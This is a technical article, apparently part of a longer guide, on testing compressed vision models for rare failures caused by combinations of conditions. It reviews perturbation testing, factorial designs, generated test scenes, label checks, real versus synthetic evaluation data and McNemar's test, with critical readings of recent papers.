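Here N is the number of images, and the sum runs over the settings being compared. Suppose the prediction for one setting is 0.72 and the measured accuracy on 1,000 images is 0.68. The statistic is 7.9, well above the usual 5% limit of 3.84 for one comparison, so the perturbations probably interact. With 100 images, the same difference gives a statistic of 0.8, which could easily be chance. The approximation behind the test also needs more images as accuracy approaches 100%, with about 900 needed at 99%.

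If every pair passes the test, Arif and colleagues consider it likely that all three perturbations are jointly independent. Assuming this saves many queries, but pairwise independence doesn't guarantee it mathematically. Three conditions can be harmless in every pair and still cause a failure together, as in the umbrella example.

### Predicting the untested settings with TestifAI

In their experiments, Arif and colleagues use a learned predictor that can allow for some interactions. Their framework, TestifAI, works as follows:

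1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their severity levels.
2. TestifAI runs the model on clean images and at every setting with one or two perturbations, which makes 91 of the 216 settings. It processes the images in batches of 100 and moves on to the next setting early if the accuracy stops changing from batch to batch.
3. It trains a random forest on the results. This is a collection of decision trees, here 100 of them, that make predictions through a series of threshold questions, such as whether the blur level is above 2. Each training example contains the severity levels and whether the model classified one image correctly at those levels.
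4. The forest predicts the accuracy at the remaining 125 settings. The tester can then ask for the average over any region, such as all settings with a zoom level above 2.

Arif and colleagues tested this on four image tasks and one language task. For the language task, the severity level is the number of edits to a sentence.

| Task | Clean score | Perturbations | Inferences saved |
|---|---|---|---|
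| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 73% |
| Small photographs in 10 classes | 94.7% | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 62% |
| Objects in driving scenes | 82.2% | Translation, scale, contrast | 73% |
| Traffic signs | 97.6% | Darkening, video coding errors, blur | 83% |
| Pairs of questions with the same meaning | 91.2% | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 58% |

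Leaving out the settings with three perturbations saves 58% of the inferences on every task. Early stopping accounts for the rest of the saving, but it made no difference for the question pairs. The paper summarises the total saving as 60–80%. The saving grows with the number of perturbations, since with four perturbations only 171 of the 1,296 settings apply two or fewer.

The paper reports an aggregate prediction error of less than 7%, but the error was larger where the perturbations were strongest. Arif and colleagues compared predicted and measured accuracy over 12 regions. One region contained the 27 settings with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, and the forest was not trained on any of them. The largest error in that region was 10.9 percentage points.

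More than 90% of the predictions for individual settings were within 10 points of the measured accuracy. This counts all 216 settings, including those used for training. If all the larger errors were among the 125 untested settings, they could affect up to 21 of them, or about one in six.

The way a random forest makes predictions suggests that it will tend to be too optimistic about severe combinations. Each tree predicts an average of outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest it has seen. If the worst pair of perturbations leaves the model with 60% accuracy and adding a third reduces it to 30%, the forest will still predict at least 60%. (In the paper's error plots, positive values mean that the forest overestimated the accuracy, although the text describes them as pessimistic.)

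The experiments support testing the simpler settings first. Arif and colleagues trained forests on equal numbers of settings, chosen either at random or in order from fewest perturbations to most. The forests trained on the simpler settings predicted more accurately. Adding some settings with three perturbations improved the predictions further, and Arif and colleagues recommend doing so when the tester suspects a more complex interaction.

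Strong combinations of perturbations can also remove the information needed to answer correctly. Arif and colleagues estimate image quality with Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the features of perturbed images with those of clean ones. In the driving scenes, two combinations with the same total severity had very different effects. Levels of 1, 1, 3 and 5 gave a KID of about 0.04 and a probably valid image, while levels of 1, 4, 5 and 0 gave 0.09 and a probably invalid one. However, some small photographs with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower KID, so people still need to check the images.

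### Rare failures behind a predicted average

TestifAI predicts average accuracy, which makes it poorly suited to finding an isolated rare failure. The forest receives the severity levels but no information about the image. It may predict 80% accuracy for a combination, but it cannot identify which images will fail. Even if every low-sun image fails at a particular setting, prediction errors of several percentage points would hide this. Early stopping could also end the test before the model has processed any of those images.

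Running TestifAI separately on low-sun images would solve this part of the problem, provided the tester has enough of them. A failure confined to one combination of levels is harder to find. With three perturbations, testing 20 of the 125 combinations at random has a 16% chance of including it. If the failure extends over eight neighbouring combinations, the chance of including at least one of them is 76%.

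A reasonable compromise is to run 111 settings, about half of the total: the 91 simpler ones and the 20 from the covering array that apply all three perturbations. The tester can compare the forest's predictions for those 20 with the measured results before relying on its predictions for the other 105. Any remaining time is best spent on the settings with the lowest predicted accuracy and on those near the settings where the forest's predictions were furthest off.

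### Fractional factorial designs

A tester who first needs to find out which conditions affect the model can run a factorial experiment, varying several factors together and comparing the average result at each level of each factor. If each factor has only a low and a high level, testing every combination of k factors takes 2^k runs. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen part of these runs, such as a half or a quarter.

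The saving has a cost, which is visible in a worked example from NIST's engineering statistics handbook. It has three factors, here called A, B and C, and eight results:

| A | B | C | Result | In the half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 33 | Yes |
| High | Low | Low | 63 | No |
| Low | High | Low | 41 | No |
| High | High | Low | 57 | Yes |
| Low | Low | High | 57 | No |
| High | Low | High | 51 | Yes |
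| Low | High | High | 59 | Yes |
| High | High | High | 53 | No |

The main effect of a factor is the average result at its high level minus the average at its low level. The half fraction, which uses four of the eight runs, gives a main effect of 8 for A, close to the 8.5 from all eight runs. For B, it gives 16, while all eight runs give 1.5.

This happens because B is high in the half fraction exactly when A and C are at different levels. Across all eight runs, the average result is 59 when A and C differ and 44.5 when they match, a difference of 14.5. The half fraction's estimate of B's effect combines this interaction between A and C with the small effect of B, and the two cannot be separated. Statisticians call this confounding or aliasing.

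NIST recommends the half fraction only when the experimenter is confident that interactions are negligible. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls the general assumption sparsity of effects, meaning that single factors and simple interactions usually matter most. That assumption is reasonable for screening a long list of conditions, but much less safe for finding failures that occur only when conditions are combined.

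*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using these designs with synthetic images. A renderer can change the lighting, viewpoint or background independently, so it can produce any combination the design requires. For five factors with two levels each, Sarkar proposes eight images instead of 32 and claims that the main effects remain unconfounded.

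The design in the paper's appendix doesn't have this property. It sets the fourth factor, D, from the combination of A and B, and the fifth, E, from the combination of A and C. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists the same design and shows that every main effect is confounded with at least one two-factor interaction. If A is dusk, B is rain and D is camera angle, a model that fails only when it rains at dusk could appear to have a problem with camera angle.

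For five factors, 16 runs are enough to avoid this. In the half fraction described in *Fractional factorial designs*, main effects are confounded only with four-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions are not confounded with each other. This design saves half of the 32 runs rather than three quarters.

One image per run is also too few to reliably reveal failures that happen only some of the time. In an eight-run design, each factor is at its high level in four images. If the model fails on 30% of low-sun images, it has a 24% chance of classifying all four correctly.

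### Finding planted faults with analysis of variance

To measure how much each factor affects a model, Sarkar uses one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The analysis groups the images by the level of one factor and calculates

F = variance between the groups / variance within the groups

Suppose three images with a plain background have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three with a busy background have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. After dividing by the degrees of freedom, the variance is 0.24 between the groups and 0.01 within them, so their ratio, F, is 24. If the background had no effect, F would be close to 1.

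Sarkar uses the results to look for coverage gaps and shortcuts. A coverage gap means the model performs poorly at levels missing from its training data. A shortcut means the model relies on something irrelevant to the task, such as an object's position when the task is to recognise its shape.

In one experiment, Sarkar planted both problems in dSprites, a set of simple images of squares, ellipses and hearts. In the 30,000 training images, each shape appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, and only 5 of the 40 orientations were present. Sarkar trained a network with about 430,000 parameters on these images and analysed its losses on 5,000 balanced images. F was 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, both statistically significant, and Sarkar reports that the method found both problems.

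The evidence for the shortcut is weaker than this suggests. A model that judges shape entirely by position gets one shape in three right wherever the object appears, so its average loss hardly changes with position. The fault is an interaction between shape and position, which one-way analysis mostly averages away. Vertical position had no planted fault but was also significant, with an F of 1.5, as was size, with an F of 5.8. By the paper's own rule, both should have been marked as possible shortcuts, but its results list neither. A tester who didn't know which faults to expect would have had four factors to investigate instead of two. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with strong interactions may need a multi-way analysis.

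In another experiment, a network had to outline objects in computer-generated scenes. Its 500 training scenes varied the objects' material but kept the light direction, light intensity, background, camera angle and amount of occlusion fixed. In an analysis of 400 balanced scenes, background complexity had the strongest effect, with an F of 89.8. Occlusion and both lighting factors had smaller effects. Camera angle had no significant effect, although it had also been fixed during training.

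Sarkar then trained both networks further on images chosen to address the diagnosed problems. One version also used pairs of images that differed in a single irrelevant factor, and penalised the network for representing them differently. For comparison, other networks received the same number of images drawn from balanced data, either at random or by domain randomisation, which varies the scene factors broadly. The score for the scenes is mean intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones and has a maximum of 1.

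| Additional training data | dSprites accuracy | Score on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0.948 |
| Targeted images, with the penalty | 75.1% | 0.998 |
| Targeted images, without the penalty | 79.0% | 0.9995 |
| Random images from balanced data | 82.4% | 1.000 |
| Domain randomisation | 85.1% | 1.000 |

The targeted images greatly improved the dSprites model, but balanced sampling improved it more. Sarkar treats the balanced results as an ideal reference because those images came from the full, balanced range of conditions. But a developer whose renderer can vary every factor can often produce a balanced set without diagnosing the failures first. The diagnosis helps explain the failures, but these experiments don't show that it leads to a better repair than balanced sampling.

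The analyses also do not show the promised reduction in test images, since they used 5,000 and 400 images rather than the eight or so that a fractional design would require. Sarkar explains that the larger balanced sets provide more statistical power and describes the small design as a minimum for cases where no such set is available. The small design's ability to find the planted faults remains untested.

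### Sensitivity to other factors after repair

After repair with the penalty, the scene model's F for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but its F for light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6, and for camera angle from 2.2 to 134.5. The dSprites model became more sensitive to size, with F rising from 5.8 to 26.3. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that a network prevented from using one irrelevant cue may use the freed capacity for another.

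At least part of the increase has a simpler explanation. F is a ratio, so it rises when the variation within the groups falls, even if the factor's own effect stays the same. In the earlier example, suppose a repair cut the standard deviation of the losses within each group to a tenth but left the averages at 0.2 and 0.6. The variance within the groups would fall by a factor of 100 and F would rise from 24 to 2,400, although the busy background would still raise the average loss by 0.4.

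This could have happened in the scene experiment, where the score rose to 0.998 and left very little error for any factor to explain. It is a less convincing explanation for dSprites, where a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The paper gives no F values for the models trained without the penalty, so it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increases. A tester who repeats this analysis after a repair should report the average loss at each level alongside F, to show whether the model has become worse in any condition.

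Sarkar also used the analysis to look for a fault planted in the image generator. The fault made an object's size change with its drawing style, so that rough objects were 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. F for style rose from 2.4 with the correct generator to 7.1 with the faulty one, and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. These changes fit the fault, but F for shape also fell by 4.1, almost as much as F for style rose, although the fault didn't involve shape. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the change was chance. Measuring the objects' size in each style would be a more direct check for a fault like this, and wouldn't require running the model.

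## Generating rare scenes and checking that they are valid

Perturbations start from an existing photograph. If the entrance camera has never recorded a person with a large umbrella in front of a low sun, the tester has to make that scene. A 3D renderer can draw it, an image-to-image model can alter an ordinary photograph, or a text-to-image model can produce the whole picture from a written description. With any of these methods, the camera model's answer may be marked wrong because the picture doesn't match its label, or because the generator left traces that cause errors in every scene. The tester has to rule out both before counting the answer as a failure.

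### Three sources of new scenes

A renderer draws an image from a 3D description of the objects, lights and camera. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) uses a renderer to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on scenes inside a car. The scenes contain a cabin, luggage, a baby seat and a human figure with adjustable height, weight, pose and expression. Sorokin and Friedl can unfasten the driver's seat belt without changing anything else, and they take the expected answer from that setting. That answer can still be wrong for the image if, for example, the driver's arm hides the belt.

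Synthetic scenes take work to build and have limited realism. Sorokin and Friedl had to fit the human figures into the cabin and supply their clothing by hand. Unusual scenes also make errors hard to interpret. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that models generally did worse on synthetic images than on comparable real ones. Some of its synthetic scenes had green marble backgrounds or a rubber duck as large as a remote control, so the extra errors may be partly due to how different these images were from the models' training data.

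An image-to-image diffusion model adds noise to a photograph and then removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "dense fog". The denoising strength sets how much noise it adds. Near the maximum, little of the original remains. At low strength, the result stays close to the photograph and keeps the real site and camera angle, so the tester can often keep the original label. But the model redraws the whole image, so it may move a lane marking or erase a distant person. Sarkar notes that diffusion generators are more realistic than procedural ones but separate the factors of a scene less cleanly, which makes it more important to check whether changing one factor also changes another.

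Limiting the edit to one region avoids part of this problem. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, a method for building difficult tests for vision-language models, repair local defects by blending the edited patch with the original:

new pixel = A × edited pixel + (1 − A) × original pixel

The mask A is 1 inside the chosen region and falls smoothly to 0 around it, so pixels further away don't change. A tester could add an umbrella this way, but not fog or low sun, which affect the whole picture.

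Text-to-image models can generate scenes without a starting photograph, using descriptions written by a language model. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* to test detectors that find vehicles in aerial images. They randomly sampled attributes such as scene type, season and weather, GPT-5 turned these into a prompt, and Google's Imagen 3 generated the image. The images didn't always match their prompts, so another model examined each one and listed the attributes it actually showed. The researchers then edited some images to add attributes that were scarce. The final set had 5,453 images covering 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather.

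The position of each vehicle still needed a label. Two vision-language models proposed 53,885 boxes, and a human annotator approved 58.5% of them. On three sets of real aerial images, approval ranged from 48.3% to 68.7%, so the low rate seems to reflect the labelling models more than the generated images. The annotator could accept or reject boxes but not add any, so a vehicle that both models missed stayed unlabelled. If a detector then found that vehicle, the detection would be counted as a false alarm.

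| Source | Control | Realism | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer or simulator | Each modelled factor separately | Depends on the 3D models and lighting | Taken from the scene settings, if the object is visible |
| Image-to-image diffusion | A description and a strength; other details may change | Keeps the real site and view, with redrawn textures | Taken from the photograph, if nothing important has moved |
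| Text-to-image | A description that the generator may not follow | Often photographic, but from no particular camera | Read from the finished image by a person or another model |

For the entrance camera, a renderer works well for scenes with low sun, where the angle of the light matters, and image-to-image diffusion works well for adding weather. Text-to-image generation is most useful for exploring scenes that nobody on the team has photographed. In every case, the tester should apply the camera's own noise, resizing and compression to the images before giving them to the model.

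Generative models also tend to be weakest on the rare scenes that testers most need. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes unrealistic outputs and text instructions that fail when an object's exact details matter. It attributes some of the unrealistic images to a shortage of training images from rare conditions.

### Using errors to choose the next scene

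Most scenes chosen at random will be easy for the model. A search loop instead uses the errors on earlier scenes to choose the next ones. Sorokin and Friedl's tool, ISU-Test, works like this:

1. The tester lists the features of a scene and their possible values, such as the light level, the driver's pose and whether the seat belt is fastened.
2. The program chooses a first group of scenes at random and renders them.
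3. The model answers fixed questions about each image, and the program compares the answers with the settings.
4. The program favours scenes with many wrong answers and scenes that differ from earlier ones. It makes new scenes by changing one feature or by mixing the features of two scenes, and excludes impossible results, such as luggage and a child on the same seat.
5. When the test budget runs out, the program reports every scene with a score at or below a chosen limit.

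For a scene with n questions, the score is

F = (w1 × c1 + … + wn × cn) / n

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the weight of the question. If four questions each have a weight of 1 and the model gets only the seat belt wrong, F is 0.75. If the seat belt has a weight of 2 and the other three have 2/3 each, F falls to 0.5, and the search concentrates more on scenes with this error.

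Sorokin and Friedl tested an industrial prototype and several general models, including GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model MoonDream. ISU-Test achieved up to 10 times the failure rate of random scenes and up to 3.6 times the coverage, so it also found more varied failures. The higher failure rate shows that the search finds failures efficiently, but it can't be used to estimate how often drivers would encounter these errors, because the search deliberately concentrates on difficult scenes.

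A loop can also work with written descriptions, as *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) shows for a vision-language model that runs on a device. A larger "teacher" model receives an image and a catalogue of known weaknesses, and writes questions that target those weaknesses. The small model answers, and the teacher grades each answer and rates the severity of any error from 1 to 5. After each round, the teacher uses the 40 most recent failures to rewrite the catalogue for the next round. This loop writes new questions about existing images, so a tester who wanted to generate scenes would have the teacher write image descriptions instead.

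Such a loop needs a rule for when to abandon an idea. *UNBOX* (2026), which refines prompts to explain what a classifier responds to, switches to a different setting, subject or action after three steps without a better score. The loop should also generate several images per prompt, since any one image may be unusual by chance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does this when testing, for example, how a classifier scores a dog standing on grass.

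A loop that rewards errors will also reward bad images. Suppose the generator sometimes leaves out the person when the prompt describes someone with an umbrella in heavy rain. The camera's model correctly detects no one, the program records a failure, and the next prompts specify larger umbrellas and heavier rain. After a few rounds, the loop may be producing mostly pictures without people. To prevent this, the tester should check each image before its score influences the next prompt.

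### A lane-following robot with generated faults

In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) used image-to-image generation to evaluate a model for a small robot, the NVIDIA JetBot. The robot had recorded 796 images on a physical track for lane following and obstacle detection. ResNet-18, a fairly small neural network, learned from normal images to predict the horizontal and vertical position of the lane's centre.

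They produced the faulty images on larger computers in three steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults such as fog, rain, glare, motion blur and dead pixels. Its output also determined the denoising strength for each one.
2. Stable Diffusion 2.1 altered the photographs to match the descriptions.
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compared each result with its description. Pasandideh and Rettberg discarded images with scores below a threshold.

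The resulting dataset contains 350,751 images, and the evaluation covers 460 fault scenarios. Making one version of each of the 796 photographs for every scenario would give 366,160 images, which is close to the actual total. Despite its size, the dataset contains at most 796 different views, all from the same track.

Pasandideh and Rettberg then stored the descriptions, images and CLIP scores in a lookup table for the robot's onboard computer, a Jetson Nano. The Jetson is too small to run the language and diffusion models in real time, so it retrieves a stored assessment for the current condition. To use the table, the robot has to recognise that condition, such as light fog, and the paper doesn't explain how. It also doesn't report the time or memory that a lookup takes. The stored errors apply only to the network that produced them, so a developer who later quantizes the network has to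 run the images again and rebuild the table.

The main measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), which grows with the distance between the predicted and correct positions. The paper also reports R², which compares the errors with the spread of the correct positions and equals 1 for perfect predictions. It gives detailed results for low-light, rain and fog scenarios.

| Images | R² | RMSE | Error within 0.10 | Error within 0.20 |
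|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.105 | Not given | Not given |
| Mildest fog scenario | 0.835 | 0.181 | 44.5% | 75.2% |
| Worst fog scenario | 0.755 | 0.209 | 31.0% | 66.2% |

Pasandideh and Rettberg emphasise that RMSE rose by 99%, from about 0.105 to 0.209. They conclude that good performance on normal images doesn't guarantee robustness in use.

### Separating the fault from the generator

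Much of this increase may not come from the faults. The lowest RMSE across all three groups was about 0.180, which is already 0.075 above the figure for normal images, or 72% of the largest increase. One scenario near this minimum was a small obstruction caused by rain, which seems too minor to do almost three quarters as much damage as the worst fog. More likely, something common to all the generated images raised the error, such as lane markings that Stable Diffusion had softened or moved.

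The R² values suggest that part of the increase may not be real at all. R² is defined as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the correct positions)

For the normal images, the mean squared error is about 0.011 and R² is 0.85, so the variance is 0.011 / 0.15, or 0.073. If the foggy images had the same correct positions, an R² of 0.755 would mean a mean squared error of 0.245 × 0.073, or 0.018. The RMSE would then be 0.134, an increase of 28% rather than 99%. For the mildest fog scenario, the RMSE would be 0.110, close to normal.

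The reported RMSE and R² agree only if the correct positions in the worst fog scenario have 2.4 times the variance of those in the normal images. The two RMSE figures therefore probably come from different sets of labels or different formulas. For example, the figures for faulty images may combine the horizontal and vertical errors into a single distance. With that formula, the normal RMSE would be about 0.148 and the largest increase would be 41%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

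Other results are also hard to interpret. The share of predictions within 0.10 fell to 31%, but Pasandideh and Rettberg say only that most predictions on normal images were within that distance, without giving an exact figure. The worst scenario is called "fog slight", which suggests that the denoising strengths don't correspond to the severity of the fault. In two of the examples with the largest errors (about 50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide), fog almost completely hid the lane markings. If a person couldn't locate the lane either, those images have no usable label.

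The CLIP filter doesn't solve these problems because it only checks whether the picture looks foggy. A foggy picture in which the lane has moved 20 pixels to the left would match the description just as well, but its label would be wrong.

Pasandideh and Rettberg leave a comparison with randomly generated faults to future work. Their study shows that a language model can supply thousands of varied test conditions, but without that comparison it doesn't show that the model's descriptions expose more failures than random settings or an ordinary fog filter would.

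### Passing normal images through the generator

A no-fault control measures how much error the generator causes by itself. The tester passes normal photographs through the generator with a neutral description, such as "a clear photograph of a building entrance", and the same denoising strength as in the fault test. A weaker setting would change the images less and understate the error. Stable Diffusion also converts every image to a compressed form and back, which can lose fine detail, so that step is worth measuring separately.

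For the entrance camera, the results might look like this:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95% |
| Converted and restored, without other changes | 93% |
| Redrawn with a neutral description | 84% |
| Redrawn with low sun | 70% |

Accuracy falls by 25 points in total, with 11 coming from the generator and 14 from adding low sun. This split is approximate, because glare may reduce accuracy more on images that the generator has already softened. The tester should also compare the results photograph by photograph. The best candidates for real failures are photographs that the model classifies correctly in the original and neutral versions but not with low sun.

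If neutral versions of the track in the lane-following study had given an RMSE of 0.175, calculated in the same way as for the faults, the worst fog would have added 0.034, about a third of the reported increase.

The generator can have a very large effect on a model's accuracy. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), MobileNetV3-small, a network designed for phones, included the right class in its top three predictions for 88.3% of real photographs of cats and dogs, but for 15.3% of generated images of them. VGG16, a much larger network, fell from 83.4% to 14.7%. A tester who generated only cats in snow could have blamed the snow for errors the model would have made on almost any generated cat.

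A renderer or text-to-image model doesn't start from an original photograph, so the control is an ordinary scene made with the same settings or prompt, without the rare condition. The tester compares the tested model's accuracy on these scenes with its accuracy on ordinary real photographs. If the gap is large, it is better to fix or replace the generator before paying anyone to check labels.

### Checking the labels by eye

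A small share of wrong labels can produce most of the apparent failures. Suppose the tester generates 1,000 images, 5% have the wrong label, and the camera's model is wrong on 3% of images. The model fails on about 28 of the 950 correctly labeled images. It gives the right answer on about 48 of the 50 mislabeled images, and the program counts each of these as a failure. More than 60% of the reported failures are then label errors.

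Lan and colleagues have people check every image that their filtering model gets wrong. An image passes only if it contains the evidence needed to answer the question, any requested edit is correct, the question is unambiguous and the reference answer matches the picture. Reviewers can correct the answer or repair a small defect instead of rejecting the image. The method discards images that the filtering model answers correctly, so accuracy on the remaining images can't be used as that model's accuracy under the condition being tested.

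For the entrance camera, reviewers should also check a random sample of the apparent successes. If the generator has erased the person but the model still predicts one, the error matches the original label and looks like a correct answer. Reviewers should label each image before they see the prompt or the model's output, because either could influence their judgement.

Reviewers should also judge realism and correctness separately, because images that look equally real can differ in how well they match the request. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists rated chest X-rays from three generators without knowing their source. Images from CompDiff and FairDiffusion looked almost equally realistic, averaging 4.17 and 4.13 out of 5. But CompDiff's images matched the requested medical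 findings better, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.01 for FairDiffusion on a scale from −2 to +2.

Reviewers also need enough time. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected about 750,000 judgements from more than 50,000 people on whether images were real or generated. Accuracy depended on scene complexity, artefact type and viewing time.

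An automatic check can remove the most obvious mistakes before human review. *ReasonEdit* (2026) asks a vision-language model whether an image shows the requested scene, and generates a new image if "no" is more likely than "yes". Testers can use the same method to check details that affect the label, such as whether a person is visible. The checking model may itself miss a small or distant person, so people still need to review the images that pass.

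### Repeating the test with a second generator

A failure seen with only one generator may come from how that generator draws skin, edges or fog. This explanation becomes less likely if the failure recurs with a second generator, tested with its own no-fault control.

Generators differ in how well their images stand in for real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 network on images from each of 13 text-to-image models. On new images from the same generator, the network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scored 79.6% and the one trained on Qwen images scored 97.9%. On real photographs, they scored 45.5% and 9.9%. By this measure, images from Qwen, the newer generator, were much further from real photographs. These figures come from using the images for training, so they don't directly show how large the gap would be in testing, but they suggest that a tester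 shouldn't choose a generator by its age or the look of its images.

Panev and colleagues compared six generators by eye before choosing Imagen 3. The open-source models often produced unrealistic perspectives or objects of inconsistent size. Inspecting the images was a sensible way to exclude poor generators, but they made all the test images with Imagen 3, so any weakness specific to that model could affect the whole diagnosis.

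Two diffusion models may share a fault, especially if both were trained on very few photographs of the rare condition. A renderer and a diffusion model make a better pair because they are less likely to go wrong in the same way. If their images give different results, the tester has to look for the difference between the two sets or check against real images.

### Collecting a few matched real images

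Only real images can show whether a failure on a generated scene also occurs outside the generator. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain that findings from synthetic data are generally not guaranteed to hold for the real data, because nobody knows which properties the generator has reproduced. They consider synthetic data suitable for exploratory work that produces plausible hypotheses. Such a failure is likewise best treated as a reason to look for the condition in reality.

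*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a neural network could easily distinguish real images from synthetic ones, even when people could not. But among models trained only on synthetic images, those with larger errors on synthetic test images tended to have larger errors on real ones. Synthetic tests may therefore help predict which models will do worse on real images, though the paper stresses the need to validate models with real data.

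For the entrance camera, a colleague could stand in the doorway when the sun is low, and again a little later when it has moved out of view. The position, clothing and background stay the same, so the pair isolates the effect of the sun fairly well. About 20 pairs can be enough to confirm a frequent failure. If the true failure rate on low-sun images is 40%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent images is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. At a true rate of 10%, the chance is 12%, so a clean result wouldn't rule out a less frequent failure. Pictures taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so they aren't independent, and the tester should spread them over several days and people.

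A control set of real images can also show whether a test is difficult only because its images are artificial. Lan and colleagues assembled such a set for one of their tasks, in which objects have an unusual number of parts. The real images were about as difficult for their filtering model as the generated ones, so artefacts are a less likely explanation for its errors on that task.

The evidence from the aerial detectors is less direct. Panev and colleagues trained three types of detector on three real datasets. On the generated images, all nine detectors scored more than one point below their overall averages on urban scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes. Adding small sets of real images from the weak scene types to the training data improved eight of the nine, by up to 13.4 points. But the main results measure these gains on the generated images. Training on real urban photographs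 helped with generated urban scenes, which suggests that the two have something in common. Confirming the original weakness would also require evidence that the detectors do worse on real urban scenes than on other real scenes.

### Synthetic images and small real samples

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a few real chest X-rays give a better estimate of a model's performance than many synthetic ones. They grouped patients by age, sex and race, and some groups had very few images. Their generator, CompDiff, represents the three attributes separately, so it can combine what it has learned from common groups to generate X-rays for a rare one.

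They used a single classifier, trained on real X-rays, and estimated its performance in each group from different sets of images. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores an image with a disease higher than one without it, averaged over 14 diagnostic labels. The reference values came from a separate collection of 28,174 real X-rays. The table gives the average difference between the estimates and those values for the nine rarest and nine most common of 27 groups.

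| Images used for the estimate | Error in the rarest groups | Error in the most common groups |
|---|---|---|
| Small real sample | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| CompDiff images | 0.023 | 0.038 |

In the rarest groups, which had 6 to 47 real test images each, the synthetic images reduced the error by 69%. In the most common groups, the real sample was almost four times as accurate. In the nine groups in between, FairDiffusion was the best estimator, with an error of 0.016 against CompDiff's 0.028.

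This pattern fits two sources of error. An estimate from a small real sample varies by chance, but the variation shrinks as the sample grows. Synthetic images can have a systematic bias that remains however many the tester generates. Suppose the camera's true accuracy in low sun is 70%. An estimate from n independent real images has a standard error of sqrt(0.7 × 0.3 / n), or about 10 points for 20 images. If generated images shift the estimate by 5 points, a large generated set is more accurate than those 20 images, but more than 84 real images would usually be better than either.

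A narrow confidence interval doesn't reveal this bias. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, Ibrahim and colleagues' real sample of 51 images gave an AUROC of 0.878, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.93. The reference value was 0.783, below that interval. The synthetic estimate, from CompDiff, was 0.777, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.82. It was more precise and more accurate here, but its interval would have been just as narrow if the generator had systematically made the disease too easy to see.

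The result also depends on the measure. On a set of synthetic X-rays that matched the whole real test set, the AUROC over eight labels differed from the real value by only 0.010. The underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with a disease that the classifier marked as having no finding, differed by 0.097. AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the images, whereas an error rate also depends on where the scores fall relative to a fixed threshold. A camera that reports a person whenever the score exceeds 0.5 also uses a fixed threshold, so synthetic images may rank its difficult conditions correctly and still give the wrong failure rate.

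Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one classifier, and recommend synthetic images as a complement to real ones for rare groups. Their generator had learned from 31,694 real X-rays from the same collection, while a camera developer will often have to use a general image generator. The developer can estimate that generator's bias by generating a common condition, such as dusk, and comparing the result with real dusk images. The bias may be larger for low sun, since the generator has probably seen fewer examples of it.

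## Comparing the compressed model with the original

Compression may not be the cause of a failure on a perturbed or generated image. If the original model makes the same mistake, a gentler quantization setting won't help. To check, the tester runs both models on the same inputs and compares their answers one by one. The tester needs labels only to decide which model was right.

### Thirty new errors and thirty corrections

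The tester should make each perturbed image once, save it and give the same file to both models. Perturbing the image separately for each model would draw different random noise, and some of the flips would then come from the noise. Suppose the entrance camera's two models process 10,000 perturbed images:

| Original model | Compressed model | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9,470 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 |
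| Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 470 |

Both models have an accuracy of 95%, but they disagree on 60 of the 10,000 images, a flip rate of 0.6%. If the 30 new errors are all on images with low sun and the 30 corrections are scattered across ordinary scenes, compression has introduced a rare failure that doesn't change overall accuracy. With more than two classes, a flip also occurs when both models are wrong but predict different classes.

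McNemar's test checks whether the two models' accuracies differ by more than chance would explain, using only the images that exactly one model gets right. If compression makes no difference to accuracy, each of these images is equally likely to be a new error or a correction. With 60 such images, a split of 30 to 30 gives no sign of a difference, while a split of 40 to 20 or a more uneven one would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time.

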